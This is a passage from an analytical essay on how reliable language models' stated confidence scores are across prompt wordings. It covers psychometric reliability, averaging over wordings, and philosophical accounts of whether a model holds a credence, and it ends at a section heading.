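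One model, GLM-5, answered 598 of the test's questions twice, three months apart, with the same prompt and settings. Its AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.759, which would move it from 20th place to 13th on the atlas's list. On 98.5% of the questions, its answers were either right both times or wrong both times, but its confidence on individual questions correlated at only 0.71 between runs.

The rankings also don't carry over to a different kind of test. For the 20 models in both the battery and the atlas, Cacioli found a rank correlation of 0.00 between the two AUROCs. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers on the battery, which made its decisions useless as a filter, but its stated confidence on MMLU had a fairly good AUROC of 0.769. Gemma 3 12B passed the battery's validity check, but its AUROC on MMLU was 0.505, barely better than guessing.

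Noise alone is unlikely to explain the lack of correlation between the battery and the atlas. Assuming reliabilities of 0.54 for the battery and 0.93 for the atlas, the two should still correlate at about 0.71 if they measure the same ability. But with 20 models, a correlation of zero has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.44 to 0.44, so a moderate relationship remains possible.

### How a questionnaire reaches 0.97

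*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reports alphas of 0.930 to 0.974, also calculated from a table with models as rows. Each model rated how well 240 statements, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", described it. It rated each statement 30 times, in a new conversation each time.

Each cell of that table is an average over 30 ratings, which removes most of the rerun noise before anyone calculates alpha. If ratings of a statement vary as much between runs as between models, a single rating has a reliability of 0.50, while the average of 30 has a reliability of 30/31, or 0.97. The published alphas therefore describe the reliability of the averages, not of the single rating a user would get by asking once.

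The study also kept only 100 of the 240 statements. Each had to load at least 0.40 on one of five factors and less than 0.30 on the others. Selecting statements this way raises the average correlation between them, and so raises alpha.

To check the effect of this selection, the study recalculated alpha from the 15 runs it hadn't used to choose the statements. The values were almost the same, from 0.931 to 0.972. Chance variation between runs is therefore unlikely to explain the high alphas, but the check used the same 25 models. In a sample that small, a statement unrelated to a factor has about a 5% chance of correlating with it at 0.40 or more in either direction. That would be about 11 of the 240 statements for each factor, and these chance correlations would reappear in new runs of the same models.

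Alpha also depends on the number of columns. The deference scale has 26 statements, and its alpha of 0.974 implies an average correlation of 0.59 between them. The battery has six tracks with an average correlation of 0.16. With 26 tracks and the same average correlation, its alpha would be 0.84.

Even the high alphas apply only to the models' self-descriptions. When the models also chose between responses to short scenarios written to cover the same traits, their ranking was unrelated to the one from self-descriptions, with an average correlation of −0.067. Self-descriptions also had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of how the models behaved.

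### Small samples and related models

When each row of data is one model, the coefficient's precision depends on the number of models, however many questions each one answers. With 20 models, the correlation of 0.51 between the battery's two halves has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.09 to 0.78. The Spearman-Brown correction changes the interval to about 0.16 to 0.87, so the test could be nearly useless or good.

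This calculation treats the 20 models as independent, but they come from only seven families. Models from one developer can share training data and methods, and two of the Qwen models are versions of the same base model with and without a reasoning mode. If the models within each family were exact copies, the sample would contain seven cases, and the interval for the uncorrected correlation would widen to between −0.39 and 0.91. The real uncertainty is somewhere between that for seven independent cases and that for 20.

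Models in the same family resemble one another. In the atlas, the average correlation between two models' subject profiles was 0.406 within families and 0.091 between them. Only the Claude family's similarity was statistically significant by itself after Cacioli corrected for testing six families. Family also accounts for about half the variance in overall AUROC, compared with about 19% expected if models were assigned to families at random. A high coefficient can therefore come largely from differences between developers, which don't help someone choose between two models from the same developer.

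Researchers can check for this by leaving out one model family at a time. When the *LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* study did so, at least 90 of the 100 statements stayed with their original factor each time. But without OpenAI's four models, the verbosity factor's similarity to its original version was only 0.61, below the usual standard of 0.95 for treating two factors as the same.

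## How many wordings must be averaged, and what does averaging leave uncorrected?

If one wording gives an unreliable confidence score, a researcher can ask in several wordings and average the replies. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how many wordings this takes. Solving it for the number of wordings gives

*k* = *R*(1 − *r*) / [*r*(1 − *R*)]

where *r* is the reliability of one wording and *R* is the reliability the researcher wants for the average. For a target of 0.80, this simplifies to 4(1 − *r*)/*r*.

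| Scores | Reliability of one | Number for 0.80 | Number for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number, label and choice, Qwen2.5 | 0.10 | 36 | 81 |
| Made-up table, absolute agreement | 0.58 | 3 | 7 |
| Two instructions, GPT-5 with web search | 0.84 | 1 | 2 |

Either of Kale's two instructions to GPT-5 gives a reliability above 0.80 by itself. Reaching 0.80 with formats like the three that Ghosh and colleagues compared would require averaging 36 of them. A study of 500 questions would then need 18,000 calls to each model instead of 500.

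In the made-up table of wordings A, B and C, the error variance of one score is 116 if shifts between wordings count as error. Averaging divides this variance by the number of wordings.

| Wordings averaged | Absolute agreement | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 10.8 points |
| 3 | 0.81 | 6.2 points |
| 10 | 0.93 | 3.4 points |
| 30 | 0.98 | 2.0 points |

The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of wordings, so halving it takes four times as many wordings. The number needed to reach a given coefficient also depends on how far apart the question averages are. In the version of the table where they are only 4 points apart, reaching a coefficient of 0.80 takes 24 wordings, even though the standard error of a single score is 10.8 points in both versions. Setting a target for the standard error instead avoids this dependence, and both versions need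 13 wordings to reach 3 points.

These projections are no more precise than the estimates they are based on. *The Dice Roll Method (2026)*, a guide to auditing the brands that models recommend, estimates how many times to repeat each query. For five versions of one question put to Gemini, the best estimate was 56 runs, but the plausible range started at 19 and had no upper limit. The coefficient in that case reflected how well the runs could distinguish the versions, so it was low partly because the versions differed little compared with the noise between runs. Such small differences are desirable when the goal is agreement between wordings.

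### Rankings become stable before levels do

If a researcher only wants to rank questions by confidence, constant shifts between wordings don't matter, and a single wording in the made-up table has a reliability of 0.88. Averaging is more useful when the level of the score matters.

Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, found the same pattern when they averaged over models instead of wordings. Seven models scored 1,946 transcripts of companies' calls with analysts on thirteen measures, such as sentiment and political risk. On average, 34.4% of the variance in scores came from differences between transcripts that were consistent across models. Another 33.4% came from some models scoring consistently higher than others, and the remaining 32.2% came from differences between models that varied by transcript.

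For a measure with exactly these shares, the average of seven models would have a reliability of 0.88 for ranking transcripts and 0.79 for the level of the scores. In the study, the seven-model average reached 0.80 for rankings on ten of the thirteen measures, but for levels on only five. Some measures would need far more models. Integrity, where agreed differences made up only 13% of the variance, would need about 27 to reach 0.80 for levels.

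### When new wordings differ from the old ones

The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that each new wording is as reliable as the old ones and correlates with them just as strongly. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us? (2026)* uses the formula to project the reliability of five language-model judges. The paper treats the assumption as approximate, because the judges come from different developers, and the projection as an upper bound.

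That projection starts from the average of the correlations between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and each of the other four judges. Five judges form ten pairs, so the calculation leaves out the six correlations among the other four. If those four agree less with each other than with Claude, the projected reliability is too high.

The assumption is hard to satisfy for the Qwen2.5 formats, because it would be difficult to invent 36 ways of asking for confidence that differ as much as a number, a label and a bet. A researcher could easily write 36 requests for a number, and their average might be very reliable, but it would measure only the numbers the model writes and could still differ from the labels and the bets.

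Even within one format, the variation in confidence depends on which part of the prompt is reworded. In the study by Xia and colleagues, stated confidence typically varied by 1.4 points when they reworded the instruction to answer and by 8.7 points when they reworded the request for confidence. Averaging over ten wordings of the instruction would reduce the 1.4 points to about 0.4 if the errors were independent. It would not reduce the 8.7 points, because all ten prompts would use the same request for confidence.

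### A hundred reruns of one prompt

Generalizability theory has a planning formula for choosing the number of wordings and reruns together. With *J* wordings and *M* reruns of each, and with shifts counted as error, the reliability of the average is

σ²(*Q*) / {σ²(*Q*) + [σ²(*W*) + σ²(*QW*)]/*J* + σ²(*e*)/(*JM*)}.

For rankings, σ²(*W*) drops out. The Stanford AIMS Lab gives a similar formula for benchmark items and raters, and Hardy and Kim give one for models and prompts.

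The number of reruns divides only σ²(*e*), the noise between runs of the same prompt. The following results use the invented variances from before: 159.56 between questions, 94.67 for shifts between wordings, 15.33 for the interaction and 6 for rerun noise.

| Wordings | Reruns of each | Calls per question | Reliability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 10.8 points |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.59 | 10.5 points |
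| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.94 | 3.3 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.99 | 1.1 points |

Averaging a hundred reruns removes almost all the rerun noise, but not the error due to wording, which is the same in every rerun. Even if the rerun noise were ten times as large, giving a single score a standard error of 13.0 points, averaging a hundred reruns would only reduce this to 10.5.

Zhou and Wen (2026) measured a similar limit for programming tests in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. They ran 16 models five times on 99 problems with two prompts. Repetition reduces the noise between runs but not the uncertainty from the choice of problems. For the median model, unlimited repetition could reduce the variance of the score by a factor of at most 1.34, which would narrow the confidence interval by 14%. The largest possible narrowing for any model was 23%. With the invented variances for confidence, the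 corresponding factor is 116/110, or 1.05.

Reruns can still be worthwhile if new wordings are expensive. Adapted to confidence scores, Zhou and Wen's formula for the best number of runs per wording is

√[(rerun variance × cost of a wording) / (wording variance × cost of a call)]

where the wording variance includes both shifts and interaction. Suppose that writing and checking a new wording costs as much as 1,000 calls, but the researcher uses it on 1,000 questions. Its cost per question is then that of one call, and the formula gives √(6/110), or 0.23. The researcher should run each wording once and spend the rest of the budget on more wordings. Zhou and Wen recommend two or three runs for a different purpose, which is to find out how large the rerun noise is.

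Studies that only rerun the same prompt can underestimate how many measurements are needed. *Beyond the Mean (2026)* tested four open models on 2,000 exam questions and found that two runs were enough for a reliability of 0.80 and three for 0.90. But Llama 3 got 906 of the questions wrong every time and 524 right every time, so the differences between questions were very large compared with the variation between runs. The reliability figures also describe accuracy under one prompt, so they don't show how many wordings a confidence score needs.

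### Reliability limits how well a score can predict correctness

Suppose that *Y* is something a confidence score *X* should predict, such as whether an answer is right (1) or wrong (0). Classical test theory splits *X* into a true score *T* and an error. If the error is unrelated to *Y*, then *X* and *T* have the same covariance with *Y*. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

correlation of *X* and *Y* = correlation of *T* and *Y* × √(reliability of *X*).

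The correlation with *T* can't exceed 1, so the upper limit mentioned in *From Prompts to Constructs* is the square root of the reliability. For the Qwen2.5 formats, this limit was 0.32. Psychometricians call this weakening of correlations attenuation.

The right coefficient for this calculation depends on how the researcher assigns wordings. If every question gets the same wording, constant shifts don't affect the correlation, so the researcher should use consistency, which is 0.88 in the made-up table and limits the correlation to 0.94. If each question gets a wording at random, the shifts add noise, so the researcher should use absolute agreement, which is 0.58 and lowers the limit to 0.76.

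The formula also shows how much averaging can improve a score's correlation with correctness. Raising reliability from *r* to *R* multiplies the correlation by √(*R*/*r*). Averaging 36 Qwen2.5 formats instead of using one would multiply it by 2.8, if the assumptions held. The potential gain is small for models that already give similar scores under different wordings. For GPT-5, averaging even an unlimited number of requests like Kale's would multiply the correlation by only 1.09, so a correlation of 0.50 would rise to 0.55.

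These limits would be wrong if the errors were related to correctness, for example if one wording raised confidence mainly on questions the model got right.

### What the average converges on

As the number of wordings grows, a question's average score approaches its mean over the pool the wordings were drawn from. If the whole pool produces inflated scores, the average is inflated too. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and has an average confidence of 85%, 90% and 95% under three wordings. Its combined score averages 90%, which is 30 percentage points above its accuracy.

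Its calibration error must be at least 30 points, because positive and negative gaps in different groups of answers don't cancel. Adding more wordings with an average confidence around 90% wouldn't lower that minimum.

Real models are often overconfident under different wordings, and averaging doesn't remove the overconfidence those wordings share. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's comparison, four small models were overconfident by more than 60 points whether they wrote their confidence as a decimal or a percentage, so averaging the two would leave them at least that overconfident. One explanation is the shared internal components that *Wired for Overconfidence* traces in Qwen2.5-3B. *I-CALM (2026)* reports that the calibration error of GPT-4o mini's stated confidence varied only slightly across four paraphrases of a prompt. If the scores are too high under all four, averaging them won't reduce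 the error much.

For any question, averaging the scores across wordings lowers the Brier score, compared with using one of the wordings at random, by exactly the variance of those scores. This is because the average squared gap between the separate scores and the outcome equals the squared gap for their mean plus that variance. The spread across the seven requests in the study by Xia and colleagues was 8.7 points. If it were the same on every question, averaging would lower the Brier score by 0.087², or about 0.008. By comparison, adding 30 points to otherwise calibrated scores raises the Brier score by 0.09.

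*Same Answer, Different Confidence (2026)* points out that AUROC, a measure of discrimination, uses only the ranking of the scores. Averaging can therefore improve AUROC by removing noise, even when every score stays 30 points too high.

The average also depends on which wordings are chosen. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models (2026)* found that criticism, approval and irrelevant cues in a prompt all raised stated confidence and weakened its association with confidence calculated from token probabilities. A researcher who included such prompts for variety would get a higher average without better evidence that the answers were right.

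Averaging cancels a shared bias if the wordings make it act in opposite directions. Asking for the chance that an answer is right in one wording and the chance that it is wrong in another can therefore both expose and remove a tendency to write high numbers. Suppose a model would report 70% without bias but tends to write numbers 15 points too high. It writes 85% for the chance that its answer is right and 45% for the chance that it is wrong. Subtracting the second number from 100% gives 55%, and the average of 85% and 55% is 70%.

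Averaging a score with its reversed version corrects only a tendency to write high numbers, which may be small in recent models. This tendency would make the two scores differ by twice its size, so the changes that Meyer and colleagues found imply that it averages at most about 2 points for DeepSeek Flash and 3 for Claude Sonnet 5. A model that misjudges its answers will be overconfident in both versions.

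### Experiments with several prompts

In an early experiment, Portillo Wightman, Delucia and Dredze (2023, *Strength in Numbers*) combined answers instead of confidence scores. They gave T0, FLAN-T5 and GPT-3 multiple-choice questions from ten datasets under many different prompts and measured confidence by how much the answers agreed. This measure was better calibrated than the probability of the answer to a single prompt. With ten prompts, a simple agreement score can only move in steps of 0.1, so they also had a language model write more prompts to make the scores finer.

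Agreement may add less when a model's stated confidence is already informative. It added less in Meyer and colleagues' study, but their extra answers all came from one prompt.

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SteerConf*, combined stated confidence from five prompts that were deliberately unequal. One was an ordinary request, and the others told the model to be very cautious, cautious, confident or very confident. If μ is the mean of the five scores and σ is their standard deviation, the combined score is

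μ × (share of prompts that gave the most common answer) × 1/(1 + σ/μ).

For example, scores of 60, 80, 85, 90 and 95 have a mean of 82 and a standard deviation of 12.1. If four of the five answers agree, the combined score is 82 × 0.8 × 0.87, or about 57.

The table compares this method with a single prompt and with five reruns of one prompt. The figures are averages over five sets of questions, and the models reasoned step by step before answering.

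| Method | GPT-3.5, calibration error | GPT-3.5, AUROC | Llama 3, calibration error | Llama 3, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 25.0 points | 0.564 | 12.2 points | 0.565 |
| Five reruns | 18.7 points | 0.730 | 13.9 points | 0.652 |
| Five different prompts | 11.7 points | 0.754 | 7.5 points | 0.745 |

The different prompts did better on average, but this isn't a fair comparison of rewording with rerunning, because Zhou and colleagues scored the reruns by agreement between the answers, without the steered confidence scores or the adjustment for their spread. The baseline is also uncertain, since the paper gives GPT-3.5's calibration error on school mathematics as 10.1 points in this comparison and 20.3 in its main results. On those questions, GPT-3.5's AUROC was higher with reruns (0.927) than with different prompts (0.856).

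Other figures in the paper suggest that averaging accounted for only a small part of the improvement in calibration. When GPT-3.5 answered without step-by-step reasoning, the very cautious prompt lowered its average confidence by 15 to 26 points, depending on the questions. The other three steered prompts changed it by less than 6 points. A plain mean across all five prompts would therefore be only 3 to 6 points below the confidence from the ordinary prompt, yet calibration error fell by 21 points, from 41.8 to 20.7.

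Most of that reduction probably came from multiplying the mean by the other two factors. Neither factor can be above 1, so they can only lower the score. This helps an overconfident model but can lower other models' scores too much. For example, when Llama 3 answered business ethics questions without step-by-step reasoning, its calibration error rose from 15.0 to 26.5 points.

The method also uses the combined score to choose which of the five answers to keep. With step-by-step reasoning, this reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy from 64.9% to 61.4% across seven sets of questions. Keeping the most common answer instead raised accuracy to 66.8%, with almost the same calibration error. Both selection rules change some of the answers being scored, so the change in calibration isn't due to the confidence scores alone.

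Unlike these experiments, *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) took a plain average of confidence over neutral paraphrases. It tested four models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements, and it measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens that encode the chosen movement. A language model reworded each instruction, for example from "pick up the coffee cup" to "grab the mug", and the researchers averaged the confidence scores over the rewordings. The robot still acted on the original instruction.

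In simulation, averaging consistently reduced calibration error across models and tasks, and more rewordings generally reduced it further. Part of the reduction may come from removing noise. If a robot has a 70% chance of success on every task but its confidence varies between 50% and 90% depending on the wording, it will succeed on only 70% of the tasks where its confidence is 90%. Averaging brings its confidence closer to 70%.

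The improvement may also have occurred because the rewordings produced lower confidence scores than the original instructions. The models were fine-tuned on the test's own groups of tasks, so unfamiliar wording may have made them less confident in their movements. That would reduce overconfidence, but the size of the correction would depend on how unfamiliar the rewordings were, and adding more of them would not make it more accurate. Comparing average confidence under the original and reworded instructions would show how much of the improvement came from this drop in confidence.

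## Is a single confidence report the model's credence?

In the made-up table, wording B gave question 2 a confidence score of 74, while wordings A and C gave it 56 and 50. If the model has one precise credence in its answer, at least two of these numbers are wrong. This suggests an argument against taking any single reply at face value:

1. A credence in a claim is one state, and every equivalent request for confidence asks about that state.
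2. If the replies report the credence, equivalent requests should therefore produce the same number, give or take a small error.
3. Equivalent requests often produce very different numbers.
4. Therefore, we can't take a single reply as the model's credence.

The conclusion is weaker than it may sound. It doesn't imply that models have no credences, just as erratic readings on a bathroom scale don't imply that people have no weight. A single reply could still be evidence about the credence, and a formula usually credited to the psychometrician Truman Kelley estimates how much it reveals about the true score:

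estimated true score = reliability × score + (1 − reliability) × average score

In the table, one wording chosen at random has a reliability of 0.58, and the average score is 65. A score of 74 then gives an estimate of 70 with a standard error of about 8 points, so the true score is probably between 54 and 86. If the reliability were 0.10 and the average score 90, even a reply of 100 would only raise the estimate to 91, and we would learn almost nothing about that particular question.

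### Does the wording give the model a reason to change its mind?

Equivalent requests can change a model's credence, contrary to what the first premise assumes, because the wording of a prompt can be evidence about the answer. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.90 in its answer, and that people ask "Are you sure?" twice as often after a wrong answer as after a right one. The question then lowers the odds that the answer is right from 9:1 to 4.5:1, so the credence should fall to 0.82. A lower score under that wording would therefore not be an error.

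Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model may update its beliefs during a conversation as it learns from the prompt.

The same arithmetic limits how much the objection can explain. On the titanium question, stated confidence was 1.00 under five instructions and 0.00 under the other five. Even if we treat these as 0.99 and 0.01, the odds changed from 99:1 in favor of the answer to 99:1 against it. For that to be a sensible update, the choice of instruction would have to be evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9,801, and a request to use minimal words can't be such strong evidence about chemistry.

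Language models can change their answers when a prompt is reworded in ways that add no evidence about the question. In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked language models 693 yes-or-no questions from psychological questionnaires and made trivial changes to the prompt, such as adding a space after a colon or replacing "Answer:" with "Response:". GPT-4 kept its answer on 88% to 95% of the questions, depending on the change, while Llama 2 7B-Chat kept its answer on only 33% to 85%. Both models are old, and a changed answer may reflect only a small change in confidence.

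### Can a stable credence produce unstable numbers?

The second premise depends on the model converting its credence into a number in the same way under every wording, which it might not do. A person who is equally sure on two occasions can still write 80% on one form and 90% on another because the forms suggest different standards.

Item response theory, a family of models from educational testing, can represent such differences. Choi and colleagues use one of these models, the graded response model, for language models that rate text. Adapted to confidence, it gives the probability that the reply to question *q* under wording *w* is at least *k*:

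P(score ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp[−*a*(*w*) × (*θ*(*q*) − *b*(*w*, *k*))])

Here *θ*(*q*) is a hidden value for the question, shared by all its wordings. Each wording has its own thresholds *b*, which set how high *θ*(*q*) must be before a given score becomes likely, and its own *a*, which sets how sharply the replies depend on *θ*(*q*).

Suppose that *a* is 2 for two wordings, but the threshold for a score of 90 or more is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. A question with a hidden value of 0.5 will get at least 90 on 73% of runs under the first wording and 27% under the second, so reported confidence can differ between wordings even when the hidden value is the same.

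This defense works only for some kinds of disagreement. If *a* is the same and only the thresholds differ, the questions should rank in the same order under each wording, apart from noise and ties. They do in the made-up table, so different thresholds could explain most of the 20-point gap between B and C. Different thresholds are a poor explanation for the results in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, where the question rankings barely matched across the three formats.

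A researcher could test the defense by defining the scale in more detail. When Choi and colleagues added detailed instructions for judging how natural a reply sounded, their measure of sensitivity to the prompt fell from 0.28 to 0.10 for GPT-4o, but rose from 0.33 to 0.44 for Llama-4-Scout. A similar experiment on confidence would add an explanation of what a score of 70 means to every wording of the prompt. If the scores then agreed much better across wordings, the conversion to numbers was probably causing much of the disagreement.

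The third premise needs evidence measured in points, because scores bunched near the maximum can have a low reliability coefficient even when they hardly disagree. The disagreement in points was total on the titanium question, but it is probably small for most pairs of similar requests to recent large models. The argument therefore holds for only some models and requests.

### A true score exists even where no belief does

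Someone might respond to the argument by averaging the model's confidence reports across many wordings and calling the result its credence. In 1888, the economist Francis Edgeworth similarly proposed treating the average verdict of competent critics as the true judgment of an essay and each critic's deviation from it as an error.

But any procedure that produces numbers with an average has a true score. A short program could count the words in a question, add 60, and then add a random error with a standard deviation of 3. If question lengths have a standard deviation of 8 words, the reliability of one score is 64/(64 + 9), or 0.88. The average of three runs has a reliability of 0.96, as high as alpha for the made-up table. The program's true scores can therefore be estimated very precisely, even though it has no beliefs.

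Borsboom (2009), in *Latent variables*, criticizes classical test theory because it defines a true score by the measuring procedure and so has no separate term for the attribute someone wants to measure.

Credences calculated from the probability of "Yes" have a related problem, because that probability also changes with the wording of the prompt. Keeling and Street think some form of consistency across prompts might solve this, but would need its own theoretical justification. We would have to explain why an average over wordings should measure a credence.

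Hofweber and colleagues define credence using only the probabilities of assent and dissent, which leaves out replies such as "probably" and "unsure". Keeling and Street object that "probably" also expresses an attitude to the claim, and that nobody knows how to combine, for example, a 70% probability of "Yes" and a 12% probability of "probably" into one credence.

### Testing for one common factor

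A latent variable model makes a stronger claim than classical test theory, and one that data can contradict. It treats the scores as effects of something unobserved. The simplest version has a single factor *F* with a different value for each question:

score on *q* under *w* = level(*w*) + loading(*w*) × *F*(*q*) + error

If the errors are independent, two wordings agree only because of the factor *F*. Among questions with the same value of *F*, knowing the score under one wording should not help predict the score under another. Psychometricians call this local independence.

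When *F* has a variance of 1, the covariance between two wordings is the product of their loadings. For A, B and C, loadings of 11.8, 12.0 and 14.1 points reproduce all three covariances in the made-up table. The fit is perfect, but it isn't evidence of anything, because three loadings can match almost any three positive covariances. With four wordings, the model requires

cov(1,2) × cov(3,4) = cov(1,3) × cov(2,4) = cov(1,4) × cov(2,3)

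and real data can violate these equations. With ten wordings there are 45 covariances and only ten loadings, which makes the test much harder to pass.

For example, suppose that three prompts ask for a number and three offer a bet. Scores correlate at 0.8 between prompts of the same type and at 0.2 between prompts of different types. If there were one factor, then for any two number prompts and two bet prompts, the product of the two within-type correlations would equal the product of two between-type correlations. Here the products are 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Yet alpha for all six prompts is 0.825, high enough for many researchers to treat them as a single scale.

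Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that latent variable models make sense only if the latent variable is real and not just a convenient summary of the scores. They treat a good fit as evidence that the variable exists, but not as proof, since many different processes can generate the same data.

Fried illustrates the alternatives in *New paper*, a blog post on psychological constructs. Items may correlate because a common cause affects them all, or because they influence one another without a common cause. A researcher may also construct a variable from the items. If the model states its confidence several times in one conversation, its answers could influence one another because it can copy its earlier number. Separate conversations prevent this. Averaging the scores across wordings constructs a variable, and that average exists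 whether or not anything caused the scores to agree.

A common cause could also be something other than credence. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, the correlation between stated confidence and probe scores was only 0.086, but it rose to 0.83 after the researchers adjusted the scores separately for each model and question set. They attribute most of the increase to differences in difficulty between these groups. Fitting a factor model to the adjusted scores could produce a strong common factor that mostly separated easy question sets from hard ones.

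Borsboom and colleagues also warn against applying such a model to individuals. If people at a certain level of intelligence have a 70% success rate on a test item, each of them might have a 70% chance of getting it right, or 70% of them might always get it right and the rest never. One test can't distinguish these cases, and repeating it would require erasing people's memories of the test.

In tables of confidence scores, the individuals are questions. Suppose 70% of the questions with the same value of *F* get a score above 90 under one wording. Each question might have a 70% chance of doing so on any run, or the same 70% might do so every time. Here the researcher can find out which is true by rerunning the prompts in new conversations. The difference matters for a single report because its reader wants to know what produced the score for one question.

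Weinberger (2015) argued that a latent variable can be a cause only if it acts within individuals. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2015) responds that this argument shows how strong the assumptions behind latent variable models are. Someone who attributes a credence to a language model needs the assumption Weinberger defends. The credence must affect the model's reply to a particular question, not just explain why some questions generally get higher scores than others.

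### Four explanations for the disagreement

Suppose equivalent wordings produce clearly different confidence scores, and the differences are too large for information in the prompts to explain. At least four accounts of the model's credence are compatible with this result.

| Explanation | Results that would favor it |
|---|---|
| One precise credence, reported with noise | One common factor fits, and the errors are independent across wordings |
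| An imprecise credence | The model accepts a range of values, which is wider when evidence is weak and doesn't shrink as researchers average more wordings |
| A credence formed afresh in each context | Scores cluster by type of request, and numbers match bets better within a context than between contexts |
| No credence | Scores follow habits or surface features of the prompt and don't predict bets or abstentions |

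If a model has one precise credence, its confidence scores should scatter around it. Keeling and Street describe a favorable case, in which a model asked 100 times about *Fight Club* most often replies 95% and nearly always replies between 93% and 97%. They find it plausible to infer a credence of about 0.95 from this, provided the sampling settings don't distort the results. But they say nobody has identified a mechanism that would make the replies follow the credence.

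If the errors were small and independent, a single report would usually be close to the credence. If they were large but independent, a useful estimate would require averaging reports across wordings. Consistent disagreement between one group of wordings and another would count against the explanation, because it would violate the one-factor model.

### Imprecise credences

Some philosophers think a person's confidence needn't correspond to one number. In *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010), Joyce discusses a coin from a factory that can make coins with any bias. Someone who knows a coin is fair should have a credence of 0.5 in heads, but someone who knows nothing about its bias has no good reason to choose 0.5 over other numbers. Joyce represents the second person's confidence by a set of probability functions, which may assign heads any probability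 from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

White (2010) objects that this leads to odd changes of mind. Suppose you have no idea whether a claim is true. A friend who knows writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, putting the true statement on the heads side. The friend hides which side is heads and tosses the coin, and it lands with the claim face up. The coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so you must have the same credence in both. If your credence in the claim is still spread over a wide range, your credence in heads must widen from 0.5 to the same range, though you seem to have learned nothing about how the coin landed. Joyce accepts this result, arguing that your evidence now connects the toss to a claim you know nothing about.

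In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), Elga argues against imprecise credences with two bets, offered one immediately after the other. One wins $15 if a claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. The other wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Accepting both guarantees a profit of $5. For someone with a precise credence *p* who cares only about money, the bets are worth

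15(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 15 − 25*p* and 15*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 25*p* − 10

dollars. At least one is always worth taking, because the first has a positive value whenever *p* is below 0.6 and the second whenever *p* is above 0.4. But if someone's credence ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, many rules for decisions with imprecise credences allow her to reject both. Elga concludes that rational credences are precise. Chandler (2014), in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that the principle behind the argument is too demanding, and that some versions of the imprecise view satisfy a slightly weaker one.

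Even if Elga is right, his conclusion concerns rational agents. A language model could have imprecise credences and be irrational for having them.

The scatter of confidence scores across prompts is different from an imprecise credence. An imprecise credence is a set of probabilities meant to describe the model's state at one time, while the scatter consists of single numbers from different occasions. A model with a precise credence of 0.5 could report anything from 40% to 60% if its reporting is noisy, and a model with an imprecise credence from 0.4 to 0.6 could report 50% every time if it always gives the midpoint.

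The gap between the highest and lowest scores also depends on how many wordings a researcher tries. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10.8 points, the gap will average 18 points with three wordings, 33 with ten and 54 with a hundred. Sending more prompts can't make the model's state of mind less precise, so the gap isn't a measure of imprecision. The standard error of the average isn't one either, because it gets smaller with more prompts.

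A better test would ask the model for the lowest and highest reasonable probabilities. It could compare a coin known to be fair with a coin of unknown bias, since the model might give 50% for both when it has to choose one number. If the model's credence is imprecise, the range should be wider for the unknown coin, and averaging over more wordings should reduce the noise in the estimates of both ends of that range without narrowing it. Giving the model the results of past tosses should usually narrow the range, but it may stay wide after any number of tosses if the credence starts as a set of every possible probability distribution over the bias.

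Elga's bets could provide a second test. However, a model that rejects both in separate conversations might simply have had a credence of 0.65 in one and 0.35 in the other. Offering the bets together would reduce this problem.

### A credence that lasts for one conversation

A language model usually starts each conversation afresh, so it might form a credence while processing a prompt, use it to produce a reply, and form a different credence the next time. Each report could then be accurate about a credence that existed only in that context. The first premise of the argument would be false, because different requests would be about different states.

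Herrmann and Levinstein leave room for a model's credence to change between paraphrases. They think philosophers agree more about how beliefs should fit together at one time than about how beliefs should persist, though they suggest some stability within a conversation may be a reasonable requirement. They also cite evidence that models represent truth in different directions of their hidden states for positively and negatively worded statements about cities, which could make the credence depend on the claim's wording.

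A researcher could test this explanation by keeping the question and answer fixed, varying the wording of the surrounding instructions, and then splitting each conversation into two branches. The model would state its confidence in one branch and decide whether to bet on its answer in the other. Both replies would come after the same text, but the model could not copy one from the other.

The researcher would then subtract each question's average from its scores, which leaves only the differences between contexts. If *D* is the part of the credence that changes with the context, the scores in the two branches contain

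number: *D* + error in the number

bet: *D* + error in the bet.

If the errors are independent, the covariance between the branches equals the variance of *D*. For example, if *D* has a standard deviation of 8 points and each error has a standard deviation of 6, the correlation is 64/(64 + 36), or 0.64. If the model reports a stable credence with noise, *D* is zero and so is the correlation. A positive correlation would still need checking, because some instructions might raise the confidence stated in both replies without affecting any credence.

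A single bet shows only whether the model answers or passes, but varying the penalty would give a finer score. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *L* points, answering is worthwhile when the probability of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*). The threshold is 0.50 for a penalty of one point, 0.80 for four and 0.90 for nine. The penalty at which the model starts to pass would give an estimate of its credence, assuming it acts to maximize points.

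If this explanation is right, software could use a confidence report to decide what to do with the answer in the same conversation, but nobody could treat the number as the model's credence under another prompt.

### What would suggest that there is no credence?

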